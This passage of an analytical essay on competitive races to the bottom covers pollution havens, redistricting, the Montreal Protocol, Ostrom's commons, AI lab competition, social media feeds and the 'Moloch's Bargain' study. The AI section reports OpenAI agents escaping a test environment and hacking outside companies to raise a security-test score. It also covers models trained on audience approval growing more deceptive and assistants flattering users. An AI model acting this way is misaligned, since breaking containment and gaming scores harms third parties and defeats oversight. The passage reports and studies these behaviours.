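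Pollution-control costs do have some effect on trade. In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor found that American net imports from Canada and Mexico between 1977 and 1986 grew most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. But dirty industry leaving the country explains little of America's cleaner air. Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker (2018) found that the main air pollutants from American factories fell by about 60 per cent between 1990 and 2008 while output grew, mostly because factories made the same products more cleanly.

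Lead pollution is a worse case. The US tightened its limit on lead in the air in 2009, and companies began sending more used car batteries to Mexico for recycling. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen (2022) found that more babies near the Mexican plants were born underweight afterward. Recycling batteries cleanly is expensive and old batteries are cheap to ship, so the growth gap between clean and dirty plants was large.

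Competition has also pushed standards up. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). Federal law lets California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the national ones, and since 1977 other states have been allowed to adopt California's limits. Carmakers couldn't afford to abandon so large a market, and building two versions of every car was expensive. In 1990 Congress raised the national standard to roughly California's level, and California then tightened its own again. German manufacturers, who already built cleaner cars for American buyers, supported stricter limits in Europe, which would hurt their French and Italian rivals more.

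A strict market can best counter a race to the bottom through rules about products. California can refuse to register a car that fails its exhaust test, wherever it was made, so a manufacturer can't avoid the test by moving its factory. Rules about production are much harder for a buyer's government to enforce, because a bar of steel looks the same whether the mill was clean or dirty. A strict market also needs legal power over what enters it, and California has that power only with federal permission. In June 2025 Trump signed resolutions cancelling permission for the state's newest car rules, including a planned end to sales of new petrol-only cars in 2035, and California sued.

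### Redrawing America's congressional districts

Each American state draws its own districts for the House of Representatives, normally once a decade after the census. A party that controls the process can win more seats with the same votes by spreading its supporters across more districts. If only one party redraws, the other loses seats. The Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that federal courts can't hear complaints about partisan maps. Congress could ban such maps in every state but has not.

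In 2025 Trump urged Texas Republicans to redraw their map mid-decade to gain five seats. California's Democrats replied with a map designed to win five for their own party, and voters approved it that November. Republicans then redrew maps in Florida, North Carolina, Ohio, Tennessee, Alabama, Louisiana and Missouri, according to Boston 25 News' *Trump-backed Republican redistricting sought a midterm edge. It didn't work*. A Supreme Court decision in April 2026 made this easier in the South by weakening protections for districts with Black majorities. Democrats also tried to redraw the maps in Virginia and New York, but courts stopped them. Some states redrew their maps for other reasons. Ohio's constitution required a new map, and Utah's, which created a Democratic-leaning district, followed a lawsuit.

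Republicans had targeted 15 seats with their new maps, not counting Missouri, where courts kept the new map out of the election. Democrats won the House easily on 3 November 2026. By the next evening, they were projected to hold ten of those 15 seats and lose two, with three undecided, and to win all five seats they had targeted in California, according to The Pulse of NH's *Who won the redistricting war?* Aggressive maps are fragile because a party with 55 per cent of a state's voters can spread them evenly and win every district, but it then loses every district if six points of the vote move to the other side.

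Democrats won at least 257 seats, but *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* (Rakich, 2026) estimates that Republicans still won several more than they would have under the 2024 maps. This contradicts some commentators, who concluded that the Republican maps had backfired. If the estimate is right, starting the contest helped Republicans even after California responded, though not enough to save their majority. Voters lost out whichever party won. Kosuke Imai, a Harvard political scientist, told Cameron (2026), in *Why Republican redistricting flopped*, that such maps reduce competition in elections. They also separate voters from representatives they know. For example, about two-thirds of the adults in one redrawn Florida district were new to its congresswoman.

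The contest also weakened the independent commissions that some states had created to take map-drawing away from politicians. California's voters set their commission's map aside until after the 2030 elections. In Colorado, Democrats proposed bypassing the commission for 2028 and 2030, but the state's highest court blocked the proposals for covering more than one subject (Lieb 2026, *Colorado court rejects November ballot initiatives aimed at redrawing congressional districts*). A conservative group then asked voters to require the commission's approval for any mid-decade map. Opponents said this would leave the state unable to answer Republican maps elsewhere, and voters rejected it (CBS News, *Colorado voters reject Amendment 86 to clarify congressional redistricting process*). A commission can bind only its own state, so a state that keeps one is restricted while others remain free to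 redraw their maps for partisan advantage.

Some politicians and voters refused to join the redistricting race. Indiana's Republican-led Senate voted down a new map in December 2025, despite pressure from Trump. The Democratic president of Maryland's Senate opposed a redraw there. Missouri's voters rejected the Republican map, and Georgia's Republican governor declined to start a redraw after the election. But on the same day as Missouri's vote, Maryland's voters made it easier for Democrats to redraw before 2028 (KJZZ, *Maryland voters set up redistricting fight for 2028*, 2026), so the next round of redistricting may already be under way.

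### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, but they destroyed the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. A country that made them kept the profit, while the damage spread across the planet. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, in Montreal, 24 countries and the European Community signed a treaty to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments required all parties to stop. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the substances the treaty controls, and in 2022 its scientific panel expected the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

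The incentives were unusually favourable. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the original cuts would cost the US about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mainly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country acted. Unlike a fish farmer deciding whether to run a filter, the US therefore stood to gain by acting alone. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements.

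Poorer countries had less to gain from the Montreal Protocol, so its designers gave them other reasons to join. The treaty barred members from trading CFCs with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. From 1991, a fund paid developing countries' costs of switching away from CFCs.

Members could also catch cheats. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal production, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply.

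### Ostrom's commons

People can sometimes stop a race to the bottom without a world treaty. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which people shared a pasture, a fishery or an irrigation canal without ruining it. One was a fishery at Alanya, in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers used to fight over the best spots. In the 1970s they worked out a rota. Each September they draw lots for numbered locations, and every day each boat moves one place along, so everybody gets a turn at the good ones. Enforcing the rota takes almost no effort, because the fisher whose turn it is to use a good spot has the best reason to object to anyone else using it, and will be there early enough to notice.

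In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The official who caught offenders kept half the fine. Elinor Ostrom studied Törbel and also places where cooperation failed. At Bodrum, on the Turkish coast, bigger boats and newcomers crowded into the fishery, the users never agreed on rules, and profits collapsed.

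By comparing systems that lasted with those that broke down, she arrived at eight design principles:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules fit local conditions, and what people take is in proportion to what they contribute.
- Most of the people who live under the rules can help change them.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences.
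- Users have a cheap and quick way to settle disputes.
- Outside governments accept the users' right to organise.
- Large systems consist of smaller ones, each with its own rules.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás (2010) checked these principles against 91 later studies and found them well supported. But communities that work well may find such rules easier to adopt, so field studies can't fully separate cause from effect. To help with this problem, Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner ran experiments, reported in *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), in which students drew on a shared resource for real money. In one version, students who couldn't talk earned only about a fifth of the possible gains, while those who could talk repeatedly, but not punish, earned nearly three-quarters. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines earned about 90 per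 cent, even after paying for the fines. Talking helped much more than the fish-farm story would suggest, but these were groups of eight people who could see the totals after every round.

### The race among AI developers

An AI company that spends longer testing a model, or waits before using it to build the next one, may lose customers, staff and investors to a company that doesn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, which is game theorists' name for the problem the fish farmers faced. Some evidence suggests that standards have slipped. The Indian politician Manish Tewari wrote in The New Indian Express that OpenAI gave GPT-4 six months of safety evaluation in 2023 but later gave the testers of its o3 model less than a week. That compares only two models from one company, and better testing tools may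 explain part of the change.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a security test. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed a week later. Its signatories included more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, some of them senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*). None of the signatories promised to slow down. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, but said only that the world would need to pace AI at some point in the future.

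Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further on 12 September and called on the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up. He preferred regulation to a voluntary pact because it would also cover companies that didn't want to cooperate. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing the companies' leaders of making an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, September 2026). The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* similarly argues that a slowdown would protect large companies from newcomers. The worry is reasonable, but laws against cartels also make it riskier for rivals to agree on safety. By November, lawyers were publishing advice on how to reduce that risk, such as *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

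In his second essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published on 30 November, Amodei proposed laws requiring risk assessments, independent tests, outside evaluators working within each company, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. He also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. He rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes critics who think his proposals are too weak, including Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that humans can't control.

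Companies have shown some restraint, though less than they have talked about. OpenAI paused training after the July break-out. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and that it now keeps each new frontier model out of most AI research for 14 days. That is far less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require of everyone, and the difference may be a rough measure of how much restraint a company thinks it can risk alone. Amodei called even the six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, released four models between mid-October and 18 November.

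The White House has obtained promises from more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported that month, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary and concern how companies check their work, so a company could keep all of them without slowing down. None of the six is a Chinese developer. Trump opposes binding rules, as Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats hold 257 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so an override would need at least 33 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

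Amodei also hopes for a "race to the top", which resembles the California effect with job applicants in place of car buyers. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic also spurs its rivals to build superintelligence faster. Applicants can also reward a company only for practices they can see. For example, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but Mowshowitz says neither has fully delivered it.

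### What the successes had in common

An agreement is easier to reach when only a few parties are involved, but that doesn't ensure they will keep it. A handful of companies made most CFCs, and the fishers of Alanya could all know one another. But redistricting involves just two national parties and they still fought, while the minimum tax has survived with 147 members.

Being able to see breaches matters for a similar reason. Air samples revealed the illegal CFCs, and a boat in the wrong place is obvious to the fisher whose turn it is to fish there. A new congressional map is just as public, but the other side could punish the breach only by drawing an unfair map of its own, which deprived different voters of a fair election.

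Companies are less tempted to cheat when they have a cheap alternative. Manufacturers could replace CFCs at modest cost, and most factories could clean up for a few per cent of their total spending. Cleaning up cost battery recyclers more, and some of their work moved to Mexico.

Penalties come closest to distinguishing the successes from the failures. The ozone treaty cut outsiders off from trade in CFCs, California kept dirty cars off its roads, other governments could collect the tax that a haven gave up, and Törbel fined farmers who broke its rules. Each penalty removed the gain from cheating without making anyone else lower a standard. The cases are few and were chosen partly because their outcomes are well known, so the pattern may not hold generally.

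AI development has few leading companies, which should make a race easier to stop. But outsiders can't easily see what a company trains in its own data centres, although AI tools for verification might change that. Unlike CFCs, more capable models have no cheap substitute. A company that promises to pace itself also risks losing its lead if it keeps the promise, and the penalty for breaking it is currently some embarrassment.

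## How does competition for attention shape culture against people's wishes?

Treaties and fines work on governments and companies but are harder to use on culture, where much of the competition is between ideas, songs, rumours and habits that no single party controls. People have only so many waking hours, so giving one thing their attention leaves less for others.

### How ideas compete

In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson treated beliefs, skills and customs as variants that people learn from one another, and worked out which ones would spread. Cultural inheritance is looser than genetic inheritance because people learn from friends and strangers as well as parents, and can change their minds.

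*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses this theory to explain why culture has served people fairly well so far. Some variants spread because they are useful, as a good recipe does when neighbours ask for it. Others spread by playing on people's weaknesses, as a frightening rumour does whether or not it is true. Others, such as cooperation, can disadvantage the individual but help the group outgrow its rivals. The same variant can spread in several of these ways. A strict religion, for example, may frighten its members and also get them to nurse one another through illness.

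Harmful cultural variants have been limited by their need for people to carry them. Suppose each member of a sect recruits an average of 0.3 new members a year. If the sect's practices ruin or drive away 20 per cent of its members each year, it grows by 10 per cent a year. If they ruin or drive away 40 per cent, it shrinks by 10 per cent. Similarly, a community whose customs wrecked its farms or its army tended to lose to its neighbours, and the customs often disappeared with it.

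This limit still allows a lot of suffering. Foot-binding lasted for centuries in China even though it crippled women, because families that practised it still raised children and married them off. Cultural evolution also differs from natural selection in that people can judge their own culture and try to change it through schools, criticism and campaigns.

### Paying to be rid of TikTok

People who use a product are probably better off than if they gave it up alone, but they might prefer that nobody had it. Economists usually assume that people who choose to use a product are better off for it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption with more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023.

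The researchers first measured how much students who used TikTok or Instagram would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everybody else kept using theirs. Each student named the lowest payment they would accept, and a computer drew an offer at random. If the student was picked and the offer was higher than their minimum, they would get the full offer and have to deactivate. Students had no reason to exaggerate, since that couldn't raise the payment and might lose them a deal they wanted.

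The researchers then described a larger study, which they would run if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at the university. In one version, they would offer all the other participants money to deactivate, and each student again named a price for doing the same. In the other, one student chosen at random would decide whether every participant, including that student, had to deactivate. Students could ask for money to choose this or offer to pay for it. The average answers from current users were:

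| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | wanted $55 | wanted $47 |
| Quitting when the others have also been asked to | wanted $39 | wanted $37 |
| Everyone taking part quits | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user is $24 worse off on a campus where everyone has the app than on one where no one does. Quitting alone would leave them another $55 worse off, or $79 in total, so they keep the app. The average Instagram user is $6 worse off when everyone has the app, and quitting alone would bring the total to $53.

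The middle row suggests that students couldn't escape just by promising one another to quit. Even when the others had been asked to leave, the average TikTok user wanted to be paid $39 to leave too. Like a fish farmer deciding whether to run a filter, the user does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. But part of the $39 may reflect the value of keeping up with friends at other universities, whom the plan would not have affected.

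These averages hide a good deal of disagreement. About 60 per cent of TikTok users would pay something for everyone to quit, but only 46 per cent of Instagram users would. Among students who didn't use TikTok, 83 per cent would pay. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief on the experiment, also reports that only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, while 57 per cent of Instagram users said they would prefer one without Instagram. This reverses the order of the two apps. Perhaps many students would like a month's break from TikTok without wanting it gone for good. Both measures show a trap, but its size is uncertain.

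The volunteers weren't typical either. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and people who love an app are more likely to refuse. Yet 39 per cent of the Instagram users who refused also said they would prefer a world without it. Some students may have doubted that the large study would happen, and on average they put the chance at about 45 per cent for Instagram. Those who thought it more likely placed a lower value on the app's existence, so scepticism probably didn't create the result. A general dislike of phones or technology companies didn't create it either, because when the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, students put a high value on everyone keeping them, and only 5 per cent preferred a world without them.

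Fear of missing out was the most common reason trapped users gave for staying. Companies can profit from this fear, because a product sells better when it is unpleasant to be without. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's iPhone, which shows texts from Android phones in green bubbles instead of blue, marking out anyone without an iPhone. If such features win customers, competition will spread them. More competition between platforms would therefore not be enough to free people, and the policy brief recommends restricting these features even in competitive markets.

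### What feeds select

Within a platform, posts compete for places near the top of people's feeds. Most platforms rank posts by how likely a user is to engage with them by clicking, replying, sharing or lingering. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet, including whether the user would stay on it for at least two minutes.

An algorithm like this may give people what they want, or it may exploit reactions they would rather not have. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tried to distinguish the two. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to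 see more like each one.

The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much tweets normally vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24. Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, by 0.06, but they liked its political tweets less than the recent political tweets, by 0.18. Twitter had found in its own tests that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. The algorithm therefore held people's attention with political tweets they said they didn't want, though they had little to complain about in its other choices.

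Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that put the tweets users said they wanted at the top. It contained less anger and hostility, but mostly because it showed fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People evidently want some of the hostility in politics, even on reflection. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of this problem. However, the simulation chose from only about twenty tweets per person, and half of them came from the engagement algorithm.

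Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) altered real feeds on X (formerly Twitter) to test whether such posts change people's feelings. *Science* published the final version of their paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The experiment ran during the American election campaign of summer 2024, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed it. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feeds to a language model. The model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility or contempt for democracy, such as support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days of normal use, some participants spent a week with flagged posts pushed far down their feeds, while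 others saw extra ones. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team removed no posts because doing so might raise worries about censorship.

On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than people with unaltered feeds, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to about three years of growing hostility between American parties. That comparison makes a small effect sound large, though the feeds were altered for only a week. In surveys inside the feed, people reported feeling less angry and sad when they saw fewer hostile posts, but this effect had faded by the final survey.

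A platform's willingness to copy the experiment depends on how much of its users' attention it would lose. The 2024 version found that hostile posts made no statistically significant difference to how long people stayed or how often they liked and shared posts. The Decoder, reporting on the published study, writes that people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. These findings may not differ much, because likes and shares moved in the same direction in the 2024 version, by amounts too small to distinguish from chance. Even a small loss of attention could deter a company that sells advertising. But by the arithmetic of growth gaps, a platform that loses one or two per cent of its users' time has many years to persuade its rivals or a regulator to close the gap.

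### Why some experiments find nothing

Other experiments found no effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithm to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. The switch did not measurably change how those users felt about the other party.

A newer experiment helps to explain this. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who moved to the algorithmic feed used X more and became somewhat more conservative. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect. One likely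 reason is that people had chosen to follow conservative activists the algorithm showed them, and kept seeing those accounts after it was off. As Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out, the Meta experiments couldn't show whether the algorithm had already shaped people's views before the researchers switched it off.

Gauthier's team found no significant change in hostility between the parties in either direction, which seems at odds with Piccardi's result. But Piccardi's team moved hostile posts specifically, while switching to a chronological feed affects posts of every kind, including sport and jokes. There is strong evidence that ranking affects what people see, and decent evidence that it can change some political opinions. It is still unsettled whether ranking makes people hate one another more over the years.

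None of these experiments measured how ranking changes what people write. If angry posts reach more readers, then politicians, journalists and ordinary users can learn to write angrier posts, and people with chronological feeds will see those posts too. Changing a few thousand feeds can't reveal an effect that works through millions of writers. That effect might be larger than anything the experiments found, or it might be small if most people post only for their friends.

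### When AI makes and chooses culture

Printing presses and feed algorithms changed how culture spreads, but people still had to create it and adopt it. Kulveit's team argue that AI could be the first technology to replace people at every stage of this process. AI systems already write stories and songs, pass on ideas in conversation, and select what people read. As they also begin to read one another's work, works and ideas that are easy for AI to understand and reproduce gain an advantage, whether or not they benefit people.

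Their example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1. Sydney did little harm, and developers now adjust their products to keep it from reappearing. It also spread largely because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that culture could spread without a human audience. But it does show that a pattern can survive in AI systems after the product it began in has changed.

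AI could also remove the limit on how much harm an idea can do to the people who hold it. A sect will die out if it loses 40 per cent of its members each year and its members recruit only enough people to replace 30 per cent. But if automated accounts bring in another 1,000 people every year, the sect settles at 10,000 members, where the 1,000 newcomers make up the yearly shortfall. It then goes on ruining people for as long as someone runs the accounts.

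The search for whatever hooks people would also get faster. Suppose the appeal of possible headlines follows a bell curve. An editor who tests ten and keeps the most clicked gets one about 1.5 standard deviations more appealing than average. A program gets one 3.2 standard deviations above average by testing a thousand, and 4.9 by testing a million. If appeal has a correlation of 0.3 with being misleading, the winner is 0.5 standard deviations more misleading than average after ten tests, 1.0 after a thousand and 1.5 after a million. Developers who train language models on audience approval automate much the same search. But if readers prefer accuracy and can recognise it, the correlation is negative, and a longer search makes headlines less misleading.

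People learn to resist such tricks, but slowly. Over decades they have become warier of spam, online radicalisation and addictive games, which Kulveit and colleagues compare to developing antibodies. If people need two years to learn to recognise a new kind of manipulation, and a new kind arrives every ten years, they are exposed for a fifth of the time. If one arrives every year, there are always two they haven't learned to recognise. AI might help people learn faster as well as speed up the arrivals, but the chapter gives less attention to faster learning.

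Much of this could happen because people like what AI offers. A chatbot can supply patience and affection that few people can match, and some people already describe chatbots as close friends or partners. An assistant may also keep its users by flattering them. As with TikTok, each person who moves more of their social life to AI may make it harder for others to stay away.

The milder outcome that Kulveit's team describe resembles the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools help Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures have little influence over the countries around them. Human culture could flourish in the same way while AI shaped most of what happened. The team concede that this isn't obviously bad, but people would find it harder to correct the culture if it became harmful to them. In the extreme version, AI systems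 make culture mainly for one another, and people can neither follow it nor benefit from it. That requires AI audiences whose tastes no longer depend on what people want, and an AI that reads the news for a person who can replace it is still far from being such an audience.

### Too much selection or too little

The economist Robin Hanson sees almost the opposite danger. In essays such as *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), he argues that modern culture is going wrong because cultures no longer compete enough with one another.

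Hanson distinguishes things that individuals or firms can vary on their own, such as tools and business methods, from norms that a whole society shares, such as how many children people should have or what earns respect. Competition still improves the first kind quickly, because anyone can try a better tool. A shared norm is harder to test, because a person who breaks it alone faces social penalties. Selection can remove bad norms only if many societies have different norms, and if those with bad ones decline or copy the others.

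The world once had thousands of fairly separate peasant cultures, and famine, disease and war destroyed many of them. Trade, travel and mass media have since merged much of the world into a few large cultures whose elites think alike. Peace and wealth let a society keep a damaging norm for generations, while activists and changing circumstances alter norms faster than before. Hanson concludes that shared norms now drift with little to correct them, like genes in a species that no longer faces predators.

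Hanson's main evidence for cultural drift is falling birth rates. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to stay steady. At 1.5, each generation is about 29 per cent smaller than the last, and little more than a third the size of the one three generations earlier. Hanson expects insular groups with large families, such as the Amish, to inherit the future if nothing changes. As with the Quiverfull movement, this depends on how many of their children stay. Low birth rates are also weaker evidence of drift than he suggests, because contraception, expensive housing and better careers for women could produce them without any failure of cultural selection.

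Hanson and those who worry about races to the bottom want different remedies. Agreements that bind the whole world would stop countries from undercutting one another, but Hanson thinks they would also make the world more uniform and hide mistakes that a dissenting country might have exposed. He wants cultures to differ more deeply and compete more. Someone who fears such competition would see this as removing the protection that has let people keep leisure, art and care for the weak.

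The two diagnoses can both be right because they concern different levels of selection. Posts, apps and slogans compete within a culture more fiercely than ever, while whole cultures compete less. This combination is bad for people because competition within a culture favours whatever catches attention, and competition between cultures used to limit the damage when badly damaged societies lost to healthier ones. According to Hanson, that limit had weakened long before AI.

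Hanson calls a norm maladaptive if it makes a culture shrink or fail, whereas the worry about competition for attention is that it gives people a culture they don't want. A couple who have one child because they like their work and free time may be living exactly as they would choose on reflection, but a society of such couples may still disappear. Bringing back strong selection between cultures would protect norms that help societies last but weaken some that people value. Historically, much of that selection worked through conquest and hunger. If a country could come to rely on AI for its work and defence, selection might not even favour societies whose people thrive.

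## What happens when AI is trained to win buyers, voters and followers?

A company can take just an afternoon to train an AI model to win customers, while cultures compete over generations. Batu El and James Zou trained two small language models this way in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) and checked whether they became less honest. Other researchers have since watched more capable models compete in simulated markets, and some have tried to keep the models honest.

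### Training a model on its audience

El and Zou used Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each has about eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, far fewer than the leading chatbots have. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign speeches for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

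OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated the audience by taking on 20 personas, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each persona read two messages about the same item, commented on them and chose one. In one training method, rejection fine-tuning, the model being trained learned to imitate the message that most personas chose. This is a small-scale form of selection, since only winning messages shape what the model writes next. In the other method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the personas' comments.

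Both methods made the models somewhat more persuasive. Each trained model competed against its untrained version, so a win rate of 50 per cent would mean no improvement. Llama won about 56 per cent of its sales contests, and Qwen won up to 57.5 per cent of its social media contests. But Qwen hardly improved at sales, winning 50.1 or 50.5 per cent depending on the method.

GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, then checked the test messages for harmful content. It flagged these percentages:

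| Harm | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
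| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Harm rose in nine of the ten rows, but most of the absolute changes were small. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57 per cent after rejection fine-tuning, from 9 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 15. Its social media disinformation rose by 189 per cent, from about 17 posts to 49. Llama's disinformation fell by 29 per cent after text feedback, from about 80 posts to 57, even though its posts became more popular.

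The labels are also broader or narrower than they sound. "Disinformation" here means any number that isn't in the source. In one post, Qwen or Llama turned a news report of at least 78 deaths in a bombing into 80. This test misses false statements without numbers and flags true numbers that the model recalled from memory. "Populism" means phrases such as "take back" or "fight for the people", which an honest candidate might use. The sales test comes closest to the ordinary meaning of deception. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the listing gave no material.

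El and Zou checked 100 messages by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 88. But the sample contained only about ten harmless messages for each type of harm. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged one in every hundred honest sales pitches, a check this small would probably miss the errors, yet they alone would exceed Qwen's starting rate. A constant error rate couldn't explain why the rates rose, though.

### Does the lying do the selling?

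The paper's summary makes success and harm look more closely linked than the table does, because it combines results from different models and training methods. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, when deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7 per cent, while the 14 per cent comes from Llama after text feedback. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in harm. Only the social media figures all come from one model and one method.

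The two figures also use different units. The 6.3 per cent is a gain of 6.3 percentage points over an even contest, but the 14 per cent is a relative increase in deception, from 2.28 per cent of pitches to 2.60, or about a third of a percentage point. A reader of the Language Log post *"Moloch's bargain"?* mocked the summary's "spurious precision", and the small counts behind it support the complaint.

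Several results suggest that lying wasn't the main reason the trained models won. Qwen's misrepresentation rose most in sales, where it gained almost no customers, while Llama became more popular on social media as it invented fewer numbers. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. On average, the models gained at least as much from training as before, but harm rose in 13 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm, down from 18. Populism and misrepresentation rose every time, while unsafe encouragement usually fell.

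El and Zou also tested whether real people preferred the trained model's writing. They showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback. People chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925 (56.2 per cent), almost exactly the rate among the simulated buyers. This is decent evidence that persuasive skill learned from simulated customers works on real ones, but it doesn't show that deception does. At a rate of 2.6 per cent, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have been misleading, so people must mostly have preferred honest pitches that were better written. The participants also weren't spending their own money, and nobody tested Qwen, the speeches or the posts on people.

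In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed four language models two listings for the same product, one honest and one with invented features added. When the false listing had only one invented feature, even the model fooled least often chose it 80 per cent of the time, and two of the others chose it at least 95 per cent of the time. Sellers can therefore gain sales by lying when the buyer is an AI that can't check their claims, and more shoppers may soon be using one.

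### Rivals who email one another

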